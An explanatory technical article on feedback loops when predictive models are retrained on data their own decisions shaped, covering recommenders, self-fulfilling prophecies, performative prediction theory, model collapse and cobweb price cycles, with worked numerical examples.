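# Runaway feedback loops and drift when optimized decisions are applied repeatedly

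## How decisions feed back into the data behind the next decisions

Many organisations use a statistical model to guide routine decisions, such as which video to show next, who gets a loan, how much stock to order, or which patient to phone after discharge. They fit the model to records of past cases, act on its predictions, and later refit it to newer records. Because the earlier predictions helped produce those newer records, the process contains a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions affect the data behind its later decisions. As the process repeats, the system can stabilise, oscillate, magnify small errors, or move into conditions that its model no longer describes. Engineers, sociologists and machine-learning researchers have all studied such loops, often using conflicting terminology.

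### Once round the loop

Some video sites rank videos by predicted watch time. Short-video feeds start the next video without a click, so clicks there reveal little about interest. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Scalar*, call watch time the primary engagement signal on these platforms, where sites log it for nearly every video they show and the predictions directly shape which videos get exposure. Ranking by predicted watch time goes back at least to the system in *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), which predicted expected watch time from logged watch time.

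The site fits a model to its logs. It decides what to show by sorting candidate videos by predicted watch time, acts by serving the top of the list, and observes how long people watch. It then retrains the model, which here means fitting it again on data from the period when the previous version was in use and deploying the result. The new logs contain watch times only for videos the site served, and those times depend partly on each video's position in the feed.

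Deployed recommenders can quickly retrain on users' responses to what they showed. *CS3* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an advertising recommender at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, that displays an item, waits for the user's response, trains on the log and periodically copies the new parameters into the live service. This cycle usually takes less than an hour and often about 30 minutes. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a YouTube recommendation model that trains on roughly 250 million examples a day, with the videos that users clicked as its targets. Operators know that their systems influence their own training data. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019), which describes a ranking system built for a large video platform, lists selection bias in user feedback among the problems and adds a correction for it.

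A deliberately simple case shows what the circuit does to an error. Suppose that cooking videos earn 20 seconds of viewing on average wherever they appear, plus half a second for every second the model predicts, because a higher prediction buys a better place in the feed:

observed watch time = 20 + 0.5 × predicted watch time

A prediction of 40 seconds reproduces itself, so 40 is a stable point: a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. If the model starts too high, at 48, viewers watch for 44 seconds. Retraining on that gives 44, then 42, then 41. The deviation from the stable point goes 8, 4, 2, 1. (At the stable point the model fits its data perfectly, even though half of the 40 seconds exists only because of the prediction.)

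The loop gain $g$ is the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a deviation. Here it is 0.5. If $e_t$ is the deviation after $t$ trips, then $e_{t+1} = g\,e_t$, so $e_t = g^t e_0$. In this simple linear loop, deviations die out if the size of $g$ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

| Loop gain | Deviation on successive trips | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | dies out on one side |
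| 1.25 | 8, 10, 12.5, 15.6 | grows on one side |
| −0.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 | alternates and dies out |
| −1.25 | 8, −10, 12.5, −15.6 | alternates and grows |

Gain counts trips, not hours, so the delay matters as well: the time between a decision and the arrival of its consequences in the training data. A gain of 1.1 doubles a deviation in a little over seven trips. That is under four hours for a loop that closes every 30 minutes and more than seven years for a model that its owner refits annually. (The gain is unlikely to be the same in both cases, since half an hour of exposure changes people less than a year of it.)

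A reinforcing loop has positive gain, so it returns a deviation with the same sign, while a balancing loop has negative gain and returns it with the opposite sign. Engineers call these positive and negative feedback, which misleads outsiders because "positive" here does not mean good. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) points to a survey that labels a loop "negative" because it does harm, although the loop is positive in engineering terms. In that loop, prison cuts people off from finance, which raises reoffending.

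A loop's sign also does not determine whether it is stable. The cooking-video loop is linear and positive, yet its errors die out, so Pagan and colleagues' claim that positive feedback guarantees instability in linear systems is too strong for a loop counted trip by trip. They are right that a balancing loop can be unstable, as the last row of the table shows, and that saturation can keep a reinforcing one from growing without limit. For example, nobody can watch more than 24 hours of video a day, so a gain above 1 cannot last forever.

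### Predictions that make themselves true or false

Sociologists described this kind of feedback loop long before anyone retrained a ranking model. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) imagined a solvent bank in 1932 that is ruined when depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and queue to withdraw their money. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first but prompts behaviour that makes it true. The prophet can then cite the outcome as proof that they were right all along, which Merton called a "reign of error". In a footnote, he described the opposite case, a prediction that fails because it changes behaviour. He called this a "suicidal prophecy", though most people now call it a self-defeating prophecy.

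Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, tightened the definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy in two ways that help with models. The belief must cause the behaviour that brings about the outcome, and at least some of the people involved must mistakenly think the belief merely reflected the facts. His test is whether a different belief would have produced a different reality. Biggs also allows beliefs that are arbitrary rather than false, since sometimes no fact existed beforehand to make the belief true or false.

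Ranking by clicks can create this kind of feedback loop. Suppose two videos are equally appealing, but 10% of viewers click whatever is at the top of a list and 5% click whatever is second. A site that estimates click rates without adjusting for position will predict 10% for whichever video started on top, and will keep it there. If the other video had started on top, the data would have supported the opposite ranking equally well.

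Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, ran an experiment close to Biggs's counterfactual. They inverted the apparent popularity of songs by unknown bands in an online music market and let 12,207 participants listen and download. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the inversion did not become real for the market as a whole, so there were limits to how far false information could change the songs' popularity.

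One reason may be that social influence affects which songs people try, but not whether they download a song after trying it. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) found this pattern in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, a reanalysis of experimental data on 14,000 users. If it holds more widely, a ranking based on downloads per listen creates a much weaker feedback loop than one based on total downloads. Full recovery is also possible in theory. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that if enough people resist the popular option and pick the best one, their choices give later people a reason to do the same, until the best one takes the lead.

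A traffic forecast can work the other way and defeat itself. Suppose 1,000 cars an hour cross a bridge when the published forecast is 1,000. If the agency forecasts 1,200, some drivers go elsewhere and only 900 cross. If it then uses 900 as its next forecast, drivers return and 1,050 cross. When it forecasts 1,050, 975 cross. Each forecast is off by half as much as the last, in the opposite direction, so the loop gain is −0.5.

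Loop gain describes self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecies on a single scale. At a gain of exactly 1, an error comes true in full, so retraining never reveals it. This is the pure form of what Merton called a "reign of error". Between 0 and 1, the prophecy is only partly self-fulfilling, and each refit removes some of the error. Below 0, the prophecy is self-defeating.

### Oscillation, amplification and drift

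Writers on "runaway" systems often conflate three outcomes. In oscillation, the sign of the error alternates. In amplification, the size of the error grows. In drift, the operating conditions move away from those that produced the model's training data. Oscillation and amplification can occur separately. In the table above, a gain of 1.25 makes the error grow with no change of sign, while a gain of −0.5 makes its sign alternate but doesn't increase its size.

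Drift can occur even in a stable feedback loop. Suppose the video site fitted its model on videos shorter than 90 seconds, and that longer videos collect more watch time. The ranking favours longer videos, so creators make them, and the average length of an upload rises from 60 seconds to 120, 150 and 165, approaching 180. The gap to 180 halves every round, so the loop is stable, with a gain of 0.5. But it settles at a length for which the model had no data. The site has left the model's domain of validity, which is the range of conditions, including decision rules, under which its predictions hold.

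An error doesn't have to cause drift, either. If an error in predicted watch time grows from one second to two, it has amplified, but the videos and the audience may be otherwise unchanged. The bridge forecast swings between 1,200 and 900, values that an agency with a few years of records has probably seen before. Amplification that continues long enough usually causes drift, unless saturation stops it first.

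Drift can also happen without a feedback loop. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, uses hospitals to distinguish the causes. An ageing population changes which patients arrive whether or not the hospital runs a model, so the drift is external, or "exogenous". If the hospital introduces a predictive triage system and patients respond by changing when they come in, the system has caused the drift, which is then "endogenous". Researchers call prediction "performative" when deploying the model changes the distribution of the data it predicts. Telling the two causes apart in practice usually requires a comparison with cases the system did not affect.

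When the triage system alters arrivals, the mix of patients changes, but the same symptoms still point to the same conditions. This is a shift in inputs, or covariate shift. Fybish and Susnjak contrast it with a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. A high-risk prediction triggers follow-up care, the care works, and patients with the same records return less often than before. This is a shift in the relation between inputs and outcomes, or concept shift. The difference matters for repair because an accurate model can stay accurate after a shift in inputs, for every kind of patient it had enough data on, whereas a shift in the relation makes it wrong about the patients it used to predict well. Causes unrelated to the model can also produce either kind of shift. For example, a new drug could lower readmissions.

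### Where a loop enters the decision pipeline

Pagan and colleagues divide an automated decision into stages and ask which stage the decision affects. A person enters the system with some real attribute, such as the ability to repay a loan, that the decision-maker cannot see directly. The decision-maker sees features that stand in for it, such as a credit score, and later perhaps an outcome, such as repayment. A model turns the features into a prediction, and a rule turns the prediction into a decision. They identify five places in this process where the decision can feed back, and they review 24 papers on feedback loops to validate their terminology.

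| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | who comes before the system | Non-native speakers abandon a voice assistant that misunderstands them. |
| Individual | the person's real attributes | Recommended news articles shift a reader's political opinion. |
| Feature | the measured stand-ins for those attributes | Repaying a loan raises the credit score that the next lender reads. |
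| Outcome | the result itself, before anyone records it | A high interest rate makes the borrower more likely to default. |
| Model | which cases enter the training data | A lender sees repayment only from the applicants it approved. |

Several of these loops can run at once. A video site may change its viewers' tastes (individual) and will change their viewing histories (feature), because what people watch depends on what the site suggests. Under this classification, retraining does not create a loop if every case enters the training data regardless of the decision and the decision changes nothing else. In lending and [predictive policing](#), however, decisions affect which cases are recorded. Police patrols, for example, record crime in the places they visit.

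Pagan and colleagues studied how the loops affect bias by simulating a site with 1,000 users in two groups. The site decides whether to recommend a single item and refits its model after each round. In the sampling version, users who do not get the recommendation leave, and newcomers join each group in proportion to its current share. The less interested group started with just over half the users, but the loop created an imbalance by shrinking it from 504 members to 89 within 10,000 steps. In the individual version, users' interests polarised. In the outcome version, where a recommendation itself made a click more likely, predictions settled about 0.2 away from users' real interest on a scale from 0 to 1.

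The feature loop did the opposite. Both groups began equally interested, but the recorded click histories understated one group's interest by 0.2. New clicks gradually corrected the histories, and after 50,000 steps the bias had almost disappeared. The model loop also improved predictions for both groups, though far more slowly for the less interested one, whose members rarely got a recommendation and so rarely produced data. Noise in the features occasionally pushed some of them over the threshold. This served as accidental exploration, because it produced data from decisions the current model did not favour.

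So a loop can reduce bias, but it is unclear how often this happens outside a simulation. Baumann, who co-wrote the classification, says only that it happens "occasionally" in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025). The feature loop corrected itself because each new click in the simulation accurately reflected the viewer's interest. On a site where position also affects clicks, the click histories would reflect the ranking as well as viewers' tastes, and the correction could stall or reverse.

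## When repeated retraining settles

The cooking-video loop is one case of a simple recurrence. If $x_t$ is the prediction after $t$ rounds of retraining, then

$$x_{t+1} = s + b\,x_t$$

where $s$ is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model and $b$ is the loop gain. (The cooking videos had $s = 20$ and $b = 0.5$.) Setting $x_{t+1} = x_t$ gives the stable point, $s/(1-b)$. Every run in this table starts at 0 with $s = 10$.

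| $b$ | First five rounds | Stable point | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.8, 19.4 | 20 | settles smoothly |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.3, 6.9 | 6.7 | oscillates and settles |
| −1.2 | 10, −2, 12.4, −4.9, 15.9 | 4.5 | oscillates more and more widely |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7, 74.4 | −50 | runs away |

The last two runs have stable points too, but retraining moves the prediction away from them. At $b = 1$ no stable point exists, and the prediction rises by 10 every round.

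Suppose saturation keeps both the prediction and the outcome between 0 and 100. The run with $b = 1.2$ then hits 100 in the seventh round and stays there. It would stay there even if $s$ fell to zero, because the model's influence would push the outcome to 120 without the limit. The prediction starts to fall only when $s$ drops below −20. So a runaway usually ends in lock-in at a limit, and an observer who arrives late will see a steady system. With $b = -1.2$, the same limits produce an endless cycle of 10, 0, 10, 0.

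If each round also adds an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, a loop with gain $b$ between −1 and 1 keeps fluctuating around its stable point. The fluctuations eventually have standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{1-b^2}$, so a stable loop can still wander far from that point if its gain is just under 1. The standard deviation is 1.15$\sigma$ at $b = 0.5$, 2.3$\sigma$ at 0.9 and 7.1$\sigma$ at 0.99.

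### Forecasts that come true after publication

A stable point is a forecast that remains correct after people react to it. Economists once doubted that such forecasts were possible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, studying prices, and Herbert Simon, studying elections, replied that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

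Let $R(p)$ be a candidate's vote share when the published forecast is $p$. Both lie between 0 and 1, so $R(p) - p$ cannot be negative at $p = 0$ or positive at $p = 1$. If $R$ is continuous, the difference must equal zero for some $p$ from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true. For example, suppose some voters turn to the underdog, so that $R(p) = 0.9 - 0.5p$. A forecast of 70% produces a share of 55%, a forecast of 50% produces 65%, and a forecast of 60% produces 60%.

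Even so, repeated correction may not lead a pollster to the right forecast. If the underdog effect were stronger, with $R(p) = 1.32 - 1.2p$ near the middle of the range, 60% would still be self-consistent, but a pollster who started at 70% and kept publishing the latest result would go to 48%, then 74.4%. Perdomo (2025) points out in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that the 1954 papers proved that such forecasts exist but left open how to find them. Some critics also reject the continuity assumption. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel (1995) for the view that social reactions are rarely smooth enough for the result to apply.

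### When plain retraining finds the stable point

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave conditions under which retraining does get there. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters and $D(\theta)$ the distribution of the data after its deployment. Their theorem has three premises:

- Sensitivity: moving the parameters by a distance $d$ moves the data by at most $\varepsilon d$. The distance between two data distributions is the least average distance that points would have to travel to turn one into the other.
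- Smoothness: moving a data point or the parameters by $d$ changes the slope of the loss by at most $\beta d$. (The loss is the penalty for prediction error that training minimises.)
- Strong convexity: as a function of the parameters, the loss is a bowl with curvature of at least $\gamma$ everywhere.

If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma < 1$, retraining converges to a unique stable point $\theta_{PS}$, and

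$$\|\theta_t - \theta_{PS}\| \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^t \|\theta_0 - \theta_{PS}\|$$

The proof compares two models a distance $d$ apart. Their data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most $\varepsilon\beta d$. If the average loss has curvature $\gamma$, a change of slope that large moves its minimum by at most $\varepsilon\beta d/\gamma$. Refitting both models therefore brings them closer whenever the ratio $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1. This ratio is an upper limit on the size of the loop gain. For squared error and a single number to predict, it equals the size of $b$.

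Convergence can still be slow. Cutting an error to a hundredth of its size takes 7 rounds at a ratio of 0.5, 44 at 0.9 and 459 at 0.99. For a model refitted monthly, 459 rounds take 38 years.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any premise is missing:

| What is missing | Example | What retraining does |
|---|---|---|
| Strong convexity | loss $y\theta$, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1 and outcome $y = \varepsilon\theta$ | jumps between −1 and 1, however small $\varepsilon$ is |
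| Smoothness | a loss with a kink, with outcome $\varepsilon\theta$ | jumps between 2 and $-1/(2\varepsilon)$ |
| A weak response | squared error, with outcome $1 + \varepsilon\theta$ and $\varepsilon > 1$ | runs away, as in the recurrence with $s = 1$ |
| A continuous response | squared error, with outcome 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise | alternates between 0 and 1 |

These are worst cases. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) more usefully describes losing a premise as losing the guarantee that retraining settles. Many working systems lack that guarantee. For instance, a neural network's loss isn't bowl-shaped in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) partly gets around this by treating the data as a function of the model's predictions rather than its parameters. This helps because squared error is bowl-shaped in the predictions,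 whatever model produced them.

Perdomo and colleagues' simulation suggests that their condition is stricter than necessary. They used 18,357 people from a public credit dataset to simulate a lender repeatedly refitting a logistic regression to predict default. Before each refit, applicants changed each of three features, such as their number of open credit lines, by $\varepsilon$ times the model's weight on that feature. Retraining converged within a few rounds for small $\varepsilon$ and diverged for large $\varepsilon$. With their penalty on large weights, the theorem applies only below about $\varepsilon = 0.027$, and only one of the values they tested, 0.01, was that low. They also tried taking a single small step towards the best fit each round instead of refitting fully. This method also converged for small $\varepsilon$, although no value they tested met its theoretical condition.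 However, the applicants followed a formula and their actual defaults never changed, so the simulation is limited evidence of how real borrowers would react.

In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call the premise that predictions influence outcomes weakly and smoothly "patently false in practice". They argue that outcomes respond discontinuously when decisions have a cutoff. For example, if doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk exceeds some threshold, the chance of illness jumps at that threshold.

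This seems too strong for a large population. The jump is real for a patient whose score crosses the threshold, but a small change in the model moves only a few patients across it, so the data as a whole shift gradually unless many patients have nearly the same score. The response could still be steep enough to make $\varepsilon$ large, which would void the guarantee.

### Stable points and best achievable models

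A stable model is the best fit for the data that people generate in response to it, but deploying a different model might change the data and result in a lower loss. The performatively optimal model has the lowest loss after people have reacted to it.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show the difference between the stable point and the optimum. The forecaster sees a feature $x = \pm 1$ and predicts heads with probability $\frac12 + \theta x$. The true probability is $\frac12 + (\mu + \varepsilon\theta)x$, so it depends on the prediction. The stable point is $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, and the optimum is $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

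Take $\mu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$. When $x = 1$, the stable model predicts heads with probability 63.3%, and heads come up 63.3% of the time. The optimal model predicts 70%, and heads come up only 65% of the time. It is overconfident, but its average squared error is slightly lower, 0.230 against 0.232, because bolder predictions make the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Retraining would undo this advantage, since a refit to the optimal model's data gives $\theta = 0.15$, and further rounds lead back to 0.133. (Whether anyone should want a model that gains accuracy by changing what it predicts is a separate matter.)

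The gap can arise under any strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error. A rule is strictly proper if honest probabilities score best when forecasts have no influence. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that for every such rule, there are cases in which the world dampens the forecast's influence and only one forecast is self-consistent, yet some other forecast scores better.

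Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie within $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ of each other, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes as the data move, so the gap is small when influence is weak. If influence is strong, a stable model can be the worst available. Perdomo proved that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that events occur exactly as often as predicted, yet explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest possible loss.

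A small example has the same property. Suppose a forecast above 50% makes an event certain, a forecast below 50% makes it impossible, and a forecast of exactly 50% gives it a 50% chance. Someone who always forecasts 50% is calibrated and has a squared error of 0.25. Any other fixed forecast has a lower error, and a forecast of 100% has none. But someone who always forecasts 50% can't learn this from the resulting data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

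### Strong feedback and stable signals

The convergence theorem applies only when the model's influence on outcomes is weak. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) argues that retraining can also work when the model's influence is much stronger than any other, as long as outcomes contain what Hardt calls a stable signal, some component that does not depend on the model.

Suppose that item $x$ earns an average outcome of $s(x) + b f(x)$ when the site deploys model $f$. The site retrains by minimising squared error plus a penalty $\delta f(x)^2$ on large predictions. This is regularization, which designers normally use to prevent overfitting. If an item's average outcome is $m$, the best prediction $a$ minimises $(a-m)^2 + \delta a^2$. The slope of that expression is zero at $a = m/(1+\delta)$, so

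$$f_{t+1}(x) = \frac{s(x) + b f_t(x)}{1+\delta}$$

The loop gain is now $b/(1+\delta)$, which the designer can bring below 1 by choosing a large enough $\delta$. Predictions then settle at $s(x)/(1+\delta-b)$. Every item has the same denominator, so the final ranking follows the stable signal.

For example, let $b = 1.2$ and $\delta = 1$, so the gain is 0.6. Video A has $s = 10$ and video B has $s = 5$, but the first model strongly favours B.

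| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9.8 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| B | 40 | 26.5 | 18.4 | 13.5 | 10.6 | 8.9 | 6.25 |

A overtakes B in the fourth round. Without the penalty, both predictions would grow without limit, and B's lead would widen every round.

Hardt's other method is normalization. After each refit, the site rescales the whole set of predictions to a length of 1, treating it as a vector with one entry per item. Write the stable signal as $\alpha u$, where $u$ has length 1, and let $\varphi_t$ be the angle between $u$ and the deployed predictions. The next refit adds $\alpha u$ to $b$ times the deployed vector. The result has a component $\alpha + b\cos\varphi_t$ along $u$ and a component $b\sin\varphi_t$ at right angles to it. If $r$ is its length, then

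$$\tan\frac{\varphi_{t+1}}{2} = \frac{b\sin\varphi_t}{r + \alpha + b\cos\varphi_t} \le \frac{b}{\alpha+b}\,\tan\frac{\varphi_t}{2}$$

The inequality holds because $r$ is at least $b + \alpha\cos\varphi_t$, which makes the denominator at least $(\alpha+b)(1+\cos\varphi_t)$. The factor $b/(\alpha+b)$ is below 1 for any positive $\alpha$, so the angle shrinks to zero unless the first model points in exactly the opposite direction. Rescaling stops the model's influence from compounding, while the stable signal pushes the same way every round. If the model's influence is nine times as strong as the signal, the factor is 0.9, and the angle takes at most 24 rounds to fall from 90 degrees to within 10 degrees. If the influence is 99 times as strong, the bound is 243 rounds.

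The method recovers the direction of the signal but not its scale. In the table, the site ends up predicting 12.5 for video A, while viewers watch for $10 + 1.2 \times 12.5 = 25$. This error is harmless if the site only needs to rank videos, but it would harm a lender that underestimated every default rate by half.

When $b$ exceeds 1, the unregularized stable point $s/(1-b)$ is negative, at −50 seconds for video A and −25 for video B. These predictions are self-consistent, since $10 + 1.2 \times (-50) = -50$. But watch time can't be negative, and the better video gets the lower prediction. So when feedback is strong, a stable model for the original objective may not be worth finding.

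If there is no stable signal ($s = 0$), enough regularization shrinks every prediction to zero, while normalization with positive $b$ keeps the first model's ranking in place forever. A stable signal doesn't guarantee a good ranking, because $s$ includes anything the model does not influence. On a video site, this could be a video's quality or a misleading thumbnail.

Hardt concludes that if clicks depend 90% on display ranking and 10% on item quality, repeated optimization will eventually settle on quality. This conclusion depends largely on the assumption of a linear response. It may not hold if a video's exposure depends on its place in the list rather than the size of its score. Suppose two videos would earn 6 and 5 clicks on merit, and the top position adds 4 more. If the weaker video starts on top, it gets 9 clicks and the stronger one gets 6. Regularization divides both predictions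 by the same number and normalization rescales them together, so the order never changes. Without exploration, the site keeps the weaker video on top, even though quality affects the clicks in every round.

Hardt covers some nonlinear responses, including click probabilities that follow an S-shaped curve, but only where the best-fitting model is still a linear function of the deployed one. Hardt also lets $b$ differ between items, which can change the direction. With $\delta = 1$, a video with $s = 10$ and $b = 0.5$ settles at 6.7, while one with $s = 8$ and $b = 1.2$ settles at 10 because it benefits more from exposure, even though its signal is weaker.

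### Estimating the loop gain from two refits

In the linear model, each change in the prediction is a fixed multiple of the change before it. Hardt uses this to measure the feedback from three successive models:

$$b = (1+\delta)\,\frac{x_{t+2} - x_{t+1}}{x_{t+1} - x_t}$$

The method doesn't require the loop to converge. The unregularized runaway in the first table went from 0 to 10 to 22. The changes were 10 and 12, so $b = 1.2$, and $s = 22 - 1.2 \times 10 = 10$. Hardt suggests that a developer could stop after two refits and jump to the stable point. That is sensible when $b$ is below 1, but when $b$ is above 1, jumping there would produce the reversed ranking described earlier, and ranking by the recovered $s$ would be safer.

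The estimate is unreliable if conditions are changing for other reasons. With $b = 0.5$, the sequence should be 0, 10, 15. If a holiday adds 3 to everyone's viewing in the second round, the last number becomes 18 and the estimate becomes 0.8. Hardt notes that the formula fails when the signal or the feedback varies over time. The estimate will also be noisy in a system that has nearly settled, because both changes are close to zero. The best time to use it is probably just after a launch or a large update.

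### Reusing old data and old models

The refits described so far use only the latest data. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, studied refits that combine datasets from several earlier deployments. In a framework based on predictions, like the one for neural networks above, they derived a condition for convergence when the developer averages the last two datasets, which allows the ratio that limits convergence to be as high as 1.155 instead of 1. In a simulated credit market, using two datasets instead of one cut the shift in loss after each deployment by nearly half, and adding more datasets gave diminishing improvements. They also found that, in the framework of Perdomo and colleagues, there are problems where no mixture of past datasets can multiply the error by less than $\varepsilon\beta/(2\gamma)$ per round.

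In the scalar recurrence, the benefit depends on the sign of the feedback. Averaging two datasets gives $x_{t+1} = s + b(x_t + x_{t-1})/2$. With $b = -1.2$, the oscillation that previously grew now runs 10, 4, 1.6, 6.6, 5.1, 3.0 and eventually settles at 4.5. With $b = 1.2$, the values run 10, 16, 25.6, 35, 46.3, which is slower than before but still a runaway. Even at $b = 1.1$, deviations grow by about 7% a round, so the higher limit of 1.155 is unreliable in a reinforcing loop. Old data dampen overshoot because they pull against the latest correction, but in a runaway they only lag behind the latest values, which slows the growth.

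A developer can also keep the old models and pick one at random for each prediction. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) proved that this mixture is stable on average, however people respond to it, if the models come from a "no-regret" learning method. Stable on average means that no single model would have had a lower expected loss on the data that the mixture generates. A no-regret method is one whose average loss over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Refitting to the whole history is such a method for strongly convex losses.

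When the response jumps at ½, refitting to the latest outcome makes the model alternate between 0 and 1 forever. If each refit uses the average of all outcomes so far, the models are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on, approaching ½. No single model is stable in this problem, but outcomes of 0 and 1 become equally common, and no fixed prediction does better than ½ on an even mixture of the two.

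Farina and Perdomo say this helps explain why common learning procedures don't produce runaway loops. That holds only in their sense of stability, which means that the developer has no reason to switch to another model. Their theorem assumes a bounded set of models, and a system locked in at a bound can count as stable. In the capped example with $b = 1.2$, a mixture of models that almost all predict 100 is stable, because the outcome would exceed 100 without the cap and no permitted model fits better. They also acknowledge that stable solutions can have the highest possible loss.

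When $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is well above 1, finding a single stable model is as hard as a class of equilibrium problems with no known efficient general algorithm. Randomizing over models avoids this obstacle. The guarantee for mixtures also holds when several learners affect one another's data, a setting in which ordinary retraining can become chaotic.

This takes many deployments, and large platforms may manage only a few dozen a year. Farina and Perdomo's other 2026 paper reduces the number needed to roughly $d\log(1/\text{error})$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. This could be practical for a credit score with ten parameters, but not for a neural network with millions. If the ratio is at most 1, the developer can average the parameters of the models in this mixture to get a single stable model. This works even when the ratio is exactly 1, where the original theorem gives no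 guarantee.

### Language models trained on model output

When developers train a language model on text that earlier models wrote, the model's output becomes its own data. Hardt analyses this as another case of a stable signal, with human text as the signal. Let $P_t$ be the model's probabilities for the next word and $P^*$ those of human text. If a share $\lambda$ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh human text, then with unlimited data and a perfect fit

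$$P_{t+1} - P^* = \lambda\,(P_t - P^*)$$

With 10% fresh text, the error falls to a tenth of its original size in 22 rounds. The fresh share can even decline over time like $1/t$, but a decline like $1/t^2$ is too fast.

With no fresh text, $\lambda = 1$ and the model doesn't change. The formula therefore doesn't predict "model collapse", in which models trained repeatedly on generated data degenerate. Hardt cites Shumailov and colleagues (2024) and others for this finding. The formula leaves out finite sampling, which is one cause of the collapse.

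A bell curve shows the effect of sampling. Each round draws $n$ values from the current curve and fits a new curve to them. A sample's spread around its own average tends to be slightly smaller than the curve's, so the expected variance is multiplied by $1 - 1/n$ each round. With $n = 100$, about 37% of the expected variance is left after 100 rounds and under 1% after 500. Rare values disappear first. The standard correction, dividing by $n - 1$ instead of $n$, keeps the expected variance constant but doesn't prevent collapse in a typical run, because chance changes multiply. For example, a variance that rises by 50% and then falls by 50% ends at 75% of its starting value.

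This happens when each new dataset replaces the last. If the developer instead keeps all earlier data, including the original sample, and adds $n$ new values each round, the expected variance falls by only $1/(nk^2)$ of its value when the pool reaches $k$ batches. The total loss is finite, and for $n = 100$ it stays below 1% however many rounds follow. Hardt cites Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) among those who found that accumulating data can stabilise such loops.

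Accumulating data slows the correction of errors, because the pool also keeps the output of early, flawed models. If 10% of each round's additions are fresh human text and the developer never discards anything, Hardt's formula implies that the initial error shrinks in proportion to $t^{-0.1}$. Reducing it to a tenth would take on the order of ten billion rounds, compared with 22 when each dataset replaces the last.

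## Oscillation from overcorrection and delay

A feedback loop oscillates when its corrections repeatedly overshoot, each turning an error into one of the opposite sign. A correction can overshoot because it is too strong or because it arrives after the error has changed. The later corrections arrive, the weaker they must be to avoid oscillation.

### Farm prices and the cobweb

Farmers decide how many pigs to raise months before they know what price they will get. If they expect the latest price to continue, they raise too many pigs after a high price. The price then falls, so they raise too few, and it climbs again. According to *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations* (Poitras, 2023), three economists independently worked out this model in 1930. Nicholas Kaldor named it the "cobweb theorem" in 1934 because the path of prices winds like a web around the point where the supply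 and demand curves cross.

In 1938, Mordecai Ezekiel listed three conditions for the model to apply. First, producers respond only to price, and they assume that the current price will continue and that their own plans won't affect it. Second, they need at least one full period to change their output. Third, the price depends on the available supply.

Suppose buyers want $100 - 2P_t$ pigs at this season's price $P_t$, and farmers bring $20 + cP_{t-1}$ pigs to market, because they planned around last season's price. The price that clears the market is

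$$P_t = 40 - \frac{c}{2}P_{t-1}$$

This is the recurrence from the previous section, with a loop gain of $-c/2$. Each run below starts at a price of 18.

| $c$ | Loop gain | Prices in successive seasons | Stable price | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 18, 31, 24.5, 27.8, 26.1, 26.9 | 26.7 | the cycle dies out |
| 2 | −1 | 18, 22, 18, 22, 18, 22 | 20 | the cycle never ends |
| 3 | −1.5 | 18, 13, 20.5, 9.3, 26.1, 0.8 | 16 | the cycle grows |

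The cycle grows when supply responds to price more strongly than demand does, which here means $c > 2$, but it can't grow forever. With $c = 3$, the price next reaches 38.8, and farmers respond by raising 136 pigs. Buyers would take only 100 even if pigs were free. If the price can't fall below zero, it then alternates between 0 and 40.

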